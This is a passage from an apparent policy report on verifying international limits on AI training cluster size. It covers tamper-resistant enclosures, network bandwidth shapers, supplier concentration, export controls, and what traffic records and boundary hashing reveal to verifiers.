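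Whether a treaty needs tamper-responsive enclosures depends on the kind of violation it must withstand. A state that wants to appear compliant must avoid leaving evidence, so Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for checking compliance. A state that openly leaves the treaty doesn't care about broken seals. It could assign thousands of experts to find a weakness, then exploit it on all its accelerators. A limit meant to survive withdrawal would therefore need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the accelerator before the tampering succeeds.

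The best certified enclosures protect small cryptographic processors. FIPS 140, a US security standard for such devices, has four levels. Petrie and Aarne found only four products on sale with the highest rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. The two companies publish little about how their protections work, so it is hard for outsiders to assess them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

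*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years of preparation.

### Heat and repairs

Accelerators are much harder to enclose than cryptographic processors because they produce so much heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall surrounds both, the heat needs another way out.

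For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path into the enclosure. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

An enclosure around a whole server tray or rack doesn't have to fit so closely around each chip, so engineers could probably design it faster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for shielded rack enclosures around systems that handle protected models. Such shielding could also help block undeclared wireless links.

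The drawback of larger enclosures is that they contain more parts that can fail. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, according to figures that Petrie and Aarne cite. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, or about 360 if nearly all 466 were unexpected. At the same rate, a rack with 72 accelerators would have about one fault a month, while a server with eight would have one about every 10 months.

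Some faults need only a restart, but others require someone to open the enclosure, which creates an opportunity to tamper. An operator could instead install spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. At one fault a month, a rack sealed for four years would have about 44 faults. If one in ten permanently disabled an accelerator, four or five spares would be enough. If most did, sealing the rack for that long would be impractical. Petrie and Aarne list the frequency of repairs as an open question.

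Spares would work better in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in one of Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbors.

### Comparing the placements

In the table, a pod is one GB200 NVL72 rack. Each of the rack's 18 compute trays holds four accelerators and four adapters for the network between racks. Apart from the counts, the entries are rough judgments.

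| Part | Number to guard | Contact with maintenance staff | Ease of enclosure | Effect of one compromised unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 72 | During repairs to its tray | Hard because of heat | One fast link out of the pod |
| Network adapter | 72, plus any for storage and users | During repairs to the same tray | Easy alone, hard together with its accelerators | One fast link out of the pod |
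| NVLink switch | 9 trays | During repairs to the rack | Easiest as part of a whole rack | Up to a ninth of the NVLink bandwidth between partitions |
| Ethernet switch | Depends on the network | During cabling changes | Fairly easy, but cables must enter | Fast links among everything on its ports |
| Optical transceiver | One at each end of a fiber | Frequent, since staff swap modules by hand | Impractical for separate modules | One fast link |
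| Shaper at the pod's edge | 1, or 2 in series | Little | Easy | No cap on the pod, if it is the only shaper |

Shapers at the edge are few in number, and tampering with them is also easier to catch with spot checks. Suppose an operator wants to join 100 racks and has to compromise at least one device in each. If the limit is in the accelerators, the operator can alter one of the 72 in each rack, and inspectors would have to examine about 215 randomly chosen accelerators for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If each rack has a single shaper, the operator has to alter all 100, so inspectors could find the violation by examining any one of them.

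However, the operator could run a hidden cable around the shapers instead of tampering with them. A verifier who relies on shapers has fewer devices to inspect but has to check every rack for other connections leading out. Lucid Computing relies on cameras and inspections for this, but leaves the full analysis of physical security to later work. Encryption in the accelerators would make a hidden cable much less useful, but many more devices would need protection.

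### When neither side trusts the device

Operators have good reasons to distrust equipment from a verifier, especially if the verifier represents a rival state. It could leak model weights or customers' data. It could also be used for sabotage, which Petrie and Aarne compare to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. A tamper-responsive enclosure increases this risk, because a false alarm or a hidden command could destroy working accelerators.

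Verifiers worry that the device is rigged in the operator's favor. A state subject to the treaty may help design or manufacture the equipment, and could leave in a weakness that only it knows about.

A chip that both sides trust is the obvious solution, but it would be very difficult to produce. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacturing gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. nacicankaya calls a globally trusted supply chain for processors "a monumental logistical challenge".

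The parties can reduce the problem by keeping the device simple. A basic shaper needs little more than a byte counter, a clock and a queue, so auditors could examine it much more thoroughly than a DPU.

Building the device with an FPGA also helps, because engineers configure its circuits after the chip is made, and it is harder for a manufacturer to plant a weakness in circuits it hasn't seen. nacicankaya gives the example of SDoT, a network card from the German company Infodas. The card is configured in a secure facility after manufacturing and is approved for German, EU and NATO networks classified as SECRET. It is a useful precedent for the technology, but its users are allies, while the parties to an AI treaty may be rivals.

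Open hardware designs let both sides examine the same plans. The ETH Zurich adapters suggest that open designs needn't be much slower. Heer and colleagues matched the performance of commercial 100 Gbit/s adapters, then added encryption and packet inspection at full speed. But many AI clusters use links of 400 Gbit/s or more. Both ETH designs also run on commercial FPGAs and use some of the manufacturer's own circuit designs, so auditors can't inspect everything.

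A published design also doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with the design. Alternatively, a device could contain three processors from different manufacturers and use the result that at least two of them agree on, so that one rigged processor couldn't control it.

Lucid Computing proposes two shapers in series, one from each side, so the sides don't have to agree on a device. But either device can block all traffic, so this doesn't protect the operator from sabotage. It also adds another part that can fail.

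Passive taps can address the fear of spying. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, the verifier's device sends out only hashes (digital fingerprints) of the traffic. The operator can see these hashes through an optical splitter and check that they match the ones it computes from the original data. An optical isolator, which lets light travel in only one direction, prevents the operator from interfering with the verifier's copy. Another stage evens out the timing of the messages, so the device can't hide information in the pauses between them.

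A shaper would report even less. It could send a byte count every minute, which the operator could compare with its own count.

A tap doesn't prevent sabotage, though, because the verifier's shaper could still stop the traffic. An operator would want a bypass in case that happened, but could also use it to evade the cap. A second pair of shapers on standby could keep the rack running without a bypass.

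## Who makes AI networking parts, and does concentration help enforcement?

A few companies dominate most layers of an AI network, but the leaders differ by layer and come from different countries. This concentration would make it easier to build a limit into new accelerators and NVLink switches. It would help much less with adapters, Ethernet switches and transceivers, because an evader needs only a few of them and can find ordinary ones almost anywhere.

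### Accelerators and scale-up switches

NVIDIA is the largest seller of accelerators. NVIDIA (2026) reported $60.4 billion in revenue from data center computing products in the three months to April 26, 2026, and another $14.8 billion from networking.

These figures are revenue, not market share. Market shares calculated from revenue would understate the accelerators that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design, because those companies mostly use the chips themselves or rent them out. Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, so Broadcom has a large role in accelerators even though it doesn't sell many under its own name.

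China is increasingly a separate market. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) forecast $108 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data center computing products to China. A limit built into NVIDIA's new accelerators would therefore miss most new Chinese clusters unless Huawei and other Chinese designers adopted it too.

NVIDIA controls the NVLink scale-up network and designs its switch chips, while Huawei designs the equivalent parts for its SuperPoDs. The size of the scale-up switch market is hard to estimate because NVIDIA's networking revenue combines NVLink with Ethernet and InfiniBand, according to Eberly in *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*. Ethernet switches for scale-up networks are only starting to sell, and the market research firm Dell'Oro Group (2026) expected their first use in the second half of 2026.

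### Ethernet and InfiniBand switches

NVIDIA is also the main supplier of InfiniBand, a business it gained by buying the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. Ethernet has more suppliers. In the first quarter of 2026, NVIDIA had 21.5% of revenue from data center Ethernet switches and Arista had 20.7%, according to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026). Cisco earned 39.5% of its $4.5 billion in switch revenue from data centers, or about 18% of the $10 billion data center switch market. Together, the three companies had about 60% of that market.

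These shares can change quickly. IDC (2025) put NVIDIA's share at 25.9% in the second quarter of 2025. That was already the largest share, although IDC's 2026 release describes the later result as NVIDIA's first time in the lead.

The ranking differs for switches that connect accelerators. In the first quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro ranked Celestica first by sales, closely followed by NVIDIA, with Arista third and Cisco fourth. Celestica is a Canadian contract manufacturer that builds switches for cloud companies. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching* puts contract manufacturers' share of all data center Ethernet switch revenue at 19.6% in the second quarter of 2025.

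Both rankings count finished switches, so they leave out Broadcom, which sells the chips inside many of them. For example, AMD compared the cost of two networks for 32,000 accelerators, one with its own adapters and one with a competitor's. Both networks used Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chips, and AMD took the switch prices from another company, Edgecore.

The market for switch chips is therefore probably more concentrated than the market for finished switches. Broadcom could add a limit to switches that several companies sell under their own names. NVIDIA, Cisco and Marvell also design switch chips, and an agreement with all four companies would probably cover most fast Ethernet switches made outside China. Huawei designs its own chips. IDC put its share of Ethernet switch revenue at 5.8% in early 2026, but that figure includes office networks and doesn't show Huawei's share of AI clusters.

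### Adapters and DPUs

Market shares for adapters are harder to establish. NVIDIA reports its adapter sales only as part of its networking revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta make adapters for their own servers, so they have no sales of these to report, and some of the largest clusters use adapters that aren't sold on the open market.

Other buyers can choose between several suppliers, including NVIDIA, Broadcom, Intel and AMD. AMD sells a 400 Gbit/s adapter for existing AI clusters and has introduced an 800 Gbit/s model for its Helios racks. In AMD's own tests, its Salina DPU handled 117 million packets per second, while NVIDIA's published figure for the BlueField-3 is 80 million. Comparing a test with a published specification is weak evidence about which is faster, but it suggests that a buyer trying to avoid a limit in NVIDIA's adapters would have a usable alternative.

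### Transceivers and the parts inside them

Chinese companies lead the market for transceivers. They supplied nearly two-thirds of the world's data center modules in 2025 and earned about 60% of the revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Innolight, a Chinese company, had about 27% of revenue, while the US companies Coherent and Lumentum had about 17% and 6%.

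Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) also ranks Innolight first by revenue, but puts the Chinese company Eoptolink second and Coherent third. The two research firms may count slightly different products. Innolight also leads by number of 800 Gbit/s modules, though Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) reports that Eoptolink, Coherent and NVIDIA are catching up.

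Innolight and Eoptolink buy the fastest signal processors for their modules from two US companies, Broadcom and Marvell. They buy lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Much of the final assembly for US customers takes place in Thailand.

If a treaty required modules to prove their identity, the signal processor could be a good place to store the secret key, because changes by two designers could reach most fast modules, including Chinese ones. But modules without a signal processor, which already have an industry standard, would need another solution.

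| Layer | Suppliers and figures | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | NVIDIA, $60.4 billion | February to April 2026 | Revenue of one company, including other computing products |
| All NVIDIA networking, including scale-up switches | NVIDIA, $14.8 billion | February to April 2026 | Revenue of one company |
| Data center Ethernet switches | NVIDIA 21.5%, Arista 20.7%, Cisco about 18% | First quarter of 2026 | Share of revenue from finished switches |
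| Ethernet switches for AI clusters | Celestica, NVIDIA, Arista, Cisco, in that order | First quarter of 2026 | Rank by sales |
| Transceivers | Innolight 27%, Coherent 17%, Lumentum 6% | 2025 | Share of revenue |
| Transceivers, all Chinese makers | Nearly two-thirds | 2025 | Share of units |

Port counts would be the most useful measure for a limit on network connections, but none of these figures includes them. Revenue gives extra weight to expensive equipment, and an old 100 Gbit/s switch that adds almost nothing to this year's revenue can still connect two pods.

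### Who fabricates the chips

The companies that design these chips mostly don't manufacture them. NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Marvell all rely heavily on TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. Google and Amazon also rely heavily on it for their accelerators. Huawei has relied mainly on Chinese factories, such as SMIC's, since US controls cut it off from TSMC.

Shared factories could help a verifier more than the small number of designers does. Inspectors at TSMC could count finished accelerators from many companies at once. A treaty could also require TSMC to reject accelerator designs that lacked an approved limit. But the factory would check only the circuits, so designers could still weaken the limit later through firmware.

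Supplier concentration helps enforcement more for accelerators than for network parts. The most competitive accelerators need advanced manufacturing, which few factories can provide, but a 100 Gbit/s adapter doesn't, and engineers can even build one from an FPGA. A country outside the agreement could therefore make adequate network chips long before it could match the latest accelerators.

The advantage may also be temporary. US controls on chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, slow China's efforts to build competing factories. But Ansari warns that the period in which manufacturing is concentrated enough to support hardware limits is getting shorter, and may last only about as long as it takes to develop and deploy them.

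TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so even the legal status of an inspection office there could be contentious.

### Why a small supplier is enough

Concentration could help enforcement because a treaty would need to bind only a few firms. Perhaps ten accelerator companies matter, and an operator can't build a forbidden cluster without their products. If one small designer refused to add the limit, the size of the problem would depend on how many accelerators it could sell.

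Even a small supplier of network parts could equip many clusters, because its products can connect other companies' accelerators. Manufacturers shipped over 42 million transceivers with speeds of 400 Gbit/s or more in 2025, by Cignal AI's count. A company with 1% of that market would have shipped about 420,000. Cisco's 256-accelerator cluster needs 1,024 transceivers, so that would have been enough for about 410 such clusters, with 105,000 accelerators in total.

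Many small companies make optical components. Cignal AI's report covers 40 suppliers, although some have merged and some mainly serve telephone companies. A treaty that bound only Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent and Lumentum would leave many other manufacturers unbound.

An evader could also gain a lot from far fewer parts. Suppose an operator has 100 racks of 72 accelerators, each behind a strict bandwidth cap. It could secretly run one 800 Gbit/s link from every rack to a single 128-port switch. At the estimated prices in AMD's comparison, the switch would cost about $80,000 and the 200 transceivers about $100,000. Even at the mid-2025 price of an H100, the 7,200 accelerators would cost over $220 million, more than 1,000 times as much as the switch and transceivers combined.

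Each rack could then send a 46 GB compressed update, enough for a model with 1.7 trillion parameters, in about half a second. The operator would also need adapters and cables, and would have to hide them from inspectors. But the market share of the largest suppliers would hardly matter, because almost any supplier could fill such a small order.

### Ordinary data centers and existing stocks

Regulators can't treat the purchase of a fast switch or adapter as a sign of AI training, because ordinary data centers use the same parts. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that servers with GPUs accounted for $87.4 billion of the $166.3 billion spent on servers worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. The remaining 47% went to servers that also need network connections, though often slower ones.

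Slower equipment is still common. In early 2026, about 30% of data center Ethernet switch revenue came from switches with speeds other than 200, 400 or 800 Gbit/s, based on IDC's figures. Buyers also spent $5.4 billion on switches for offices and campuses. A rule requiring a license for every switch above a low speed limit would cover much of this equipment, including many switches in schools and hospitals.

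A new rule would also leave existing parts in place. Cignal AI's growth figures imply that manufacturers shipped roughly 65 million fast transceivers in 2024 and 2025 combined, and many of these will keep working for years.

A cluster-size limit could add to the stock of spare parts. Operators that had to remove the fast links between their pods would be left with large numbers of unused transceivers, switches and cables. Governments could buy and destroy these parts or put them in monitored storage. Otherwise, an operator that wanted to cheat could reconnect its old network without buying anything.

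### Combining slower parts

A ban on only the fastest parts would do little, because an operator can use several slower ones together. In AMD's comparison, for example, a 1.6 Tbit/s transceiver costs $900 and an 800 Gbit/s one costs $500, so two slower ones provide the same bandwidth for $1,000, or 11% more.

The same is true of switches. A switch with 128 ports at 800 Gbit/s has the same total capacity as one with 64 ports at 1.6 Tbit/s, and costs about 20% more. AMD used these prices to argue that its faster adapter would save money, so the prices are unlikely to understate the extra cost of slower parts.

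Combining slow parts to match a faster one gets harder as the speed difference grows. Matching the eight 400 Gbit/s accelerator ports on one of Cisco's servers would take 320 ports at 10 Gbit/s, which is impractical. Conventional training across many servers would therefore suffer if an operator could get only very slow parts.

Training methods that send infrequent, compressed updates remove most of this obstacle. One 10 Gbit/s port could send the 2 GB update of a 72-billion-parameter model in 1.6 seconds, a negligible delay if updates are 20 minutes apart. To seriously slow this kind of training, a ban on parts would have to cover speeds found in ordinary office equipment.

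### Open standards

Open networking standards make it easier for new suppliers to enter the market. Ultra Ethernet adapts Ethernet to large AI and scientific clusters, and ESUN adapts it for scale-up networks. UALink is an open alternative to NVLink, and its first specification, released in 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one scale-up network.

AMD supports all three and promotes them as a way for customers to avoid depending on one company. That dependence is useful to a verifier, because NVIDIA could add a limit to NVLink switches by changing its own products, and an operator with an NVLink rack would have few substitutes. If many companies made compatible scale-up switches, each would have to adopt the limit.

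Standards could also help enforcement. A standards group could define one way for accelerators and switches to prove their identities, so engineers wouldn't have to design a separate system for each manufacturer. Independent laboratories could test products against the standard. But a manufacturer could still sell equipment without the identity check, so the standard would be effective only if accelerators refused to connect to such equipment.

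Companies other than NVIDIA are already building some of the functions a limit would need into their products. AMD's Helios racks let operators divide 72 accelerators into isolated groups, which AMD calls vPods. AMD also makes the packet processing in its adapters programmable, so customers can adopt new network protocols without replacing hardware. Engineers could use this programmability to add a bandwidth cap to existing adapters, but an operator could also use it to remove one.

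### What US export controls cover

As of late 2026, the main US export controls on AI hardware apply to accelerators and complete systems rather than to network parts in general. Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Department's control list covers chips above certain performance thresholds, and entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them.

Export controls cover some network parts because they are inside a controlled system. For example, an exporter needs a license to send China a GB200 NVL72 rack, which includes NVLink switches. The speed of an accelerator's own connections can also affect whether it needs a license. In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell China the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with earlier rules, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

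Ethernet switches, adapters and transceivers sold separately normally fall outside those two entries. An older entry, 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s. It exempts passive parts and some types of network controller, so whether it covers a particular product depends on how that product is classified. Other rules restrict exports to particular buyers, including Huawei, regardless of the equipment's speed.

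Conditions on some US export licenses also limit foreign companies' ability to build large GPU clusters and rent them out. These conditions rely on the buyer's compliance after delivery. Ansari points out that export controls don't by themselves give regulators a way to check how buyers use the hardware or whether someone has diverted it through another country.

The US government could go further and control fast network equipment specifically to prevent large clusters. Such a rule would be most effective for NVLink switches, which are hard to replace. It would be much less effective for transceivers because Chinese companies already supply most of them. However, controls on US signal processors could disrupt production of the fastest transceivers.

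### Leverage for one country and distrust in the other

Export controls work best when companies in one country make something that buyers elsewhere can't easily replace. That country can then act alone, without the buyers' consent. A treaty needs much more cooperation, because each government has to accept devices that limit cluster size inside its own data centers, possibly for many years.

Concentration gives the United States power over exports, but it also gives China a reason to distrust US devices. After members of Congress proposed mandatory security features for exported chips, China's government publicly questioned whether NVIDIA's H20 chip had built-in vulnerabilities. NVIDIA denied that it did. A treaty device that really could slow or disable a Chinese cluster would raise stronger suspicions, especially if a US company held the signing keys.

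A supplier can also face conflicting demands from two governments. China approved NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox with conditions. In September 2025, Chinese regulators preliminarily found that NVIDIA had violated those conditions by offering Chinese customers weaker products, which it had done to comply with US export controls. If a cluster-size limit depended on NVIDIA's switches and adapters, both governments might pressure the company over how it applied the limit.

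US officials have similar concerns about Chinese equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has barred new telecom equipment from companies such as Huawei and ZTE. It extended the ban to more Chinese network equipment in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026).

Transceivers show how dependence on Chinese suppliers can restrain such measures. Reports in the summer of 2026 said that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese models. Counterpoint Research estimated that Western manufacturers could not replace the leading Chinese suppliers' output within 12 to 24 months. In September, the FCC adopted stricter rules on components from blacklisted companies, but *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported that the rules did not cover Chinese transceivers.

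The United States and China depend on each other for optical modules. Leading Chinese module makers earn over 90% of their revenue from 800 Gbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s modules abroad, mainly from US cloud companies, and they need US signal processors to build them. Either country could therefore hurt the other by cutting off supplies, which might give both a reason to keep an agreement for as long as they depended on each other.

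But each side also has a reason to reduce its dependence. Most US and Japanese transceiver suppliers had already left the market by 2020, according to Lightwave's *LightCounting reports leadership shakeups in optical transceiver market* (2023), and Chinese companies took over much of the business. A treaty built around today's suppliers would need a way to add new ones. A device that both sides could inspect would be a firmer basis for trust than either side's current position in the market.

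## What would a verifier learn from each placement?

A bandwidth cap can convince a verifier that training across pods would be very slow, and it reveals almost nothing about what the operator runs. A system that only monitors traffic has to reveal more, because the verifier needs enough detail to tell permitted traffic from forbidden traffic. That detail can expose a model's approximate size and how a company trains it. Researchers have proposed giving the verifier only hashes of the traffic and checking the original data inside a protected facility, but nobody has built the complete system.

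### Evidence from each device

The table assumes that each device works as intended and that the verifier knows which links it covers.

| Device | Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Signed list of partners | Which chips had fast links to each other | What the chips computed |
| Network adapter | Bytes exchanged with each partner | How much data passed through that adapter | Traffic on NVLink and undeclared adapters |
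| Switch | Time, size, sender and recipient of each transfer | Which machines worked together, and often how | Traffic inside each server |
| Shaper | Its setting, confirmed by attestation or inspection | Traffic on the link stayed below the cap | What the traffic was for |
| Network tap | A copy or hash of the data | What crossed the link | Traffic on other links |

One accelerator's partner list doesn't show the size of a cluster, so the verifier has to combine the lists from all the accelerators. Under Fixed Set, the verifier already knows the approved list, so a signed confirmation reveals nothing new about the operator.

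A verifier can check adapter counts against each other. If A's adapter records sending 10 TB to B, B's should record receiving about the same amount from A. A large difference suggests a fault or an altered device.

Accelerators could supply much richer evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip could log its own activity for confidential analysis, which would give a verifier the clearest view of how the operator uses it. But raw data from a chip can also leak secrets. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a spy program that identifies other programs on the same machine from NVLink timings and performance counters. The test used small AI models, so it is weak evidence about frontier models, but it is a reason to have a chip report only its communication partners.

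### What switch records reveal

Switch records can reveal a lot about training jobs, even without the content of the traffic. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used them in *LLMPrism* to find slow training jobs on a cloud platform whose customers kept their settings private.

The software treats any two GPUs that exchange data as part of the same job, and joins these pairs into larger groups. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switch, so the software uses a map of the data center to merge groups that occupy the same servers. It then finds the training steps by looking for longer gaps between transfers. Finally, it uses transfer sizes to distinguish intermediate results passed along a pipeline, which are all the same size, from gradient exchanges, which produce transfers of several sizes.

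The software found 19 training jobs in one minute of records from 2,880 GPUs, and the team confirmed them with the users. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly identified the type of exchange between every pair of GPUs. In another test, its timeline of the training steps differed from the job's own logs by at most 0.3%.

Those customers weren't trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive operator could add dummy traffic, vary the transfer sizes or send data through storage. So the results are better evidence of what an honest operator would reveal than of whether a verifier could catch a dishonest one.

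### Working backward from a regular exchange

Suppose switch records show 128 pods exchanging data every 6.2 seconds. Each pod has 128 H100s and sends and receives about 810 GB per exchange. These figures are based on the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, with the number of pods set to match the 16,384 H100s Meta used.

The verifier can estimate the model's size by assuming that each pod holds one copy and sends a full set of gradients:

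parameters = data sent per exchange / bytes per parameter

At two bytes per parameter, the estimate is 405 billion parameters, which is correct. The interval suggests a step time of 6.2 seconds, and the number of pods suggests 128 copies of the model.

Calculating traffic from a known model is reliable. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that, for GPT-style models, the architecture and how the operator divides the work determine the traffic between each pair of GPUs. Inferring the model from the traffic is less certain, because different models and methods can produce the same traffic.

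| Inference | Simplest reading | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 405 billion parameters | About 200 billion with four bytes per parameter, or with gradients averaged around a ring; far more with compression |
| Step time | 6.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds if the pods exchange updates every 30 steps |
| Copies of the model | 128 | 512 if each pod holds four copies and combines their gradients first; 64 if each copy spans two pods |

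Other evidence, such as memory capacity, can narrow these ranges. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues used, 810 GB would be enough for a model with 30 trillion parameters. But a pod of 128 H100s has only about 10 TB of memory, so it could hold at most about 1.3 trillion parameters if training takes 8 bytes per parameter, as Lucid Computing assumes.

The verifier could also distinguish 64 copies from 128. If each copy spanned two pods, the pods with the first half of the model would exchange gradients only with one another, as would those with the second half, so the records would show two groups of 64 pods. Four copies inside one pod would be harder to detect, because they could combine their gradients over NVLink before anything reached the switch.

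A power meter might show how long each training step takes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how a facility's power use rises and falls with each training step, while inference lacks this regular rhythm. If power rose and fell every 0.2 seconds and exchanges happened every 6.2 seconds, that would suggest about 30 steps between exchanges. But power delivery equipment can filter out the rhythm at some frequencies.

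The records can also expose details of the training method. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If the verifier assumes that the H100s run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it can calculate the tokens processed in each step:

16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 6.2 / (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 16.5 million

The settings in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* imply 16.8 million. The estimate is this close only because the verifier guessed the number format and exchange method correctly, and a competitor may be able to guess them too.

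Less detailed records would protect much of this information. The monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built sampled every 15 seconds, so bursts of training traffic appeared as a flat line. In this example, it would show a steady average of 131 GB/s per pod, the same as it would show for a model twice as large with steps twice as long.

### Why a cap needs less data

With a cap, the verifier only has to know that the cap is low enough, that the device enforces it and that no other route leaves the pod. Inspectors can check all of this without seeing the traffic or working out what the operator is doing. They would learn the size of each pod and the most data it could exchange, both of which the agreement might specify anyway.

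A shaper that also reported byte counts would reveal more. At four bytes per token, 1 MB/s of text corresponds to about 250,000 tokens per second, so a competitor could estimate how busy the service was. The operator could hide this by filling the unused bandwidth with meaningless data, so that the count always equaled the cap. The verifier would lose nothing it needed, because a well-chosen cap is low enough to enforce the limit even when the operator uses all of it.

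Monitoring without a cap is harder. Suppose a pod receives 62 GB in a burst. The operator might be loading a model with 32 billion parameters to serve new users, or updating it during reinforcement learning. The verifier couldn't tell which from a byte count alone. It would need to know where the data came from, how often such transfers happened, or what they contained, and each of these reveals more about the operator's work.

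A verifier also learns less from a cap. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge, a cap can't show which model is being used for inference, so an agreement that allowed only approved models would need evidence about content.

### Hashing all traffic at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose collecting that evidence without showing the content to the verifier. Their gateway would hash all data entering or leaving the data center. Anyone with the data can recompute this digital fingerprint, but nobody can work backward from it to the data, except by guessing. The process would work as follows:

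1. The gateway groups packets and hashes the contents of each group. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, and both sides record when they arrive.
2. The operator stores the original data, with a record of which users' requests and answers went into each hash.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and demands the originals.
4. The operator sends the originals to a protected facility, which recomputes the hashes. If they match, the facility runs the declared model on the same requests and checks that it gives the same answers.
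5. The facility reports the result without releasing the data.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, with one token in each packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator would have to supply both requests and the matching parts of both answers.

The operator can't change its account later, because the verifier already has the hashes. A successful check shows that the data crossed the boundary and that the declared model could have produced it, neither of which a bandwidth cap can show. The facility could also check whether the model was approved and what users did with it, even using software written after the gateway recorded the traffic.

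However, hidden training might send nothing across the boundary until it finished, so the verifier would also need to show that the declared work accounted for nearly all of the data center's computing capacity. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, leaving just 0.1% of capacity unaccounted for would leave 100 accelerators, more than six times MIRI's limit. Hashes at the outer boundary would therefore complement a cluster-size limit rather than replace it.

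### The cost in trust and complexity

Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that for 100,000 GPUs, the operator would have to keep up to 1,260 PB of outgoing data per year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the data center's cost. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token is sent in its own message. The verifier would store 200 PB of hashes a year with one hash per message, or 2 PB if each hash covered 100 messages.

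Grouping messages also makes the hashes harder to guess. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. The team estimates that one specialized chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing more packets together.

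The hashes have to be long enough that different packets almost never share one. The first accidental match among 64-bit hashes would occur after about 5.4 billion packets, according to a formula from Amodo Design. A 400 Gbit/s link can carry that many of the smallest packets in nine seconds. At the same rate, the first match among 128-bit hashes would take over 1,000 years.

An operator might also look for false data with the same hash as the real data. The fastest methods in Amodo's tests prevent this with a secret key. But in the gateway design, the operator must recompute the hashes, which it can't do without the key. BLAKE3, the tested method that needs no key, kept up with 400 Gbit/s only when packets were 9,000 bytes long.

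Rerunning the model is a bigger problem. Accelerators can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next token. If the facility tolerates these differences, an operator can use them to hide data in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at 0.1 bits per token, or 40 Mbit/s for 200,000 GPUs at full output. At that rate, an operator could send the 2 GB compressed update of a 72-billion-parameter model in less than seven minutes. A low cap at the edge of each pod would restrict all traffic, including this hidden data.

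Operators can make inference exactly repeatable by recording details such as the software version and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's release of software that does this for a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed. If every operator did the same, the facility could reject any output that didn't match exactly. But the facility would also need to receive every change to an operator's software.

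Both sides have to trust the facility's verdict, and the operator has to be sure that the facility doesn't leak data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes at least three small, isolated clusters inside the operator's data center. The operator would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the third. The clusters would run the same checks and release a result only if they agreed. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly proposes a data center that both sides have verified, and concludes that such a scheme could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

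A hardware fault or a software bug could also cause a check to fail, so a failed check would not prove that the operator had cheated. An operator could cheat and blame the equipment if the verifier accepted every such excuse, but treating every error as a violation could destroy the agreement through false alarms. The parties would need to test the system for common errors and agree in advance on how to investigate the rest.

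### Releasing less information

Totals reveal less than records of individual transfers. A daily total for each pod would hide the step time and which pods communicated with each other. *FLINT* (2026), which studied training spread over a 5G network, offers some support for reporting only totals. It found that coarse communication statistics were not enough to tell modern types of model apart, but it also used more detailed radio data to infer a model's architecture. A 5G network is also very different from a data center.

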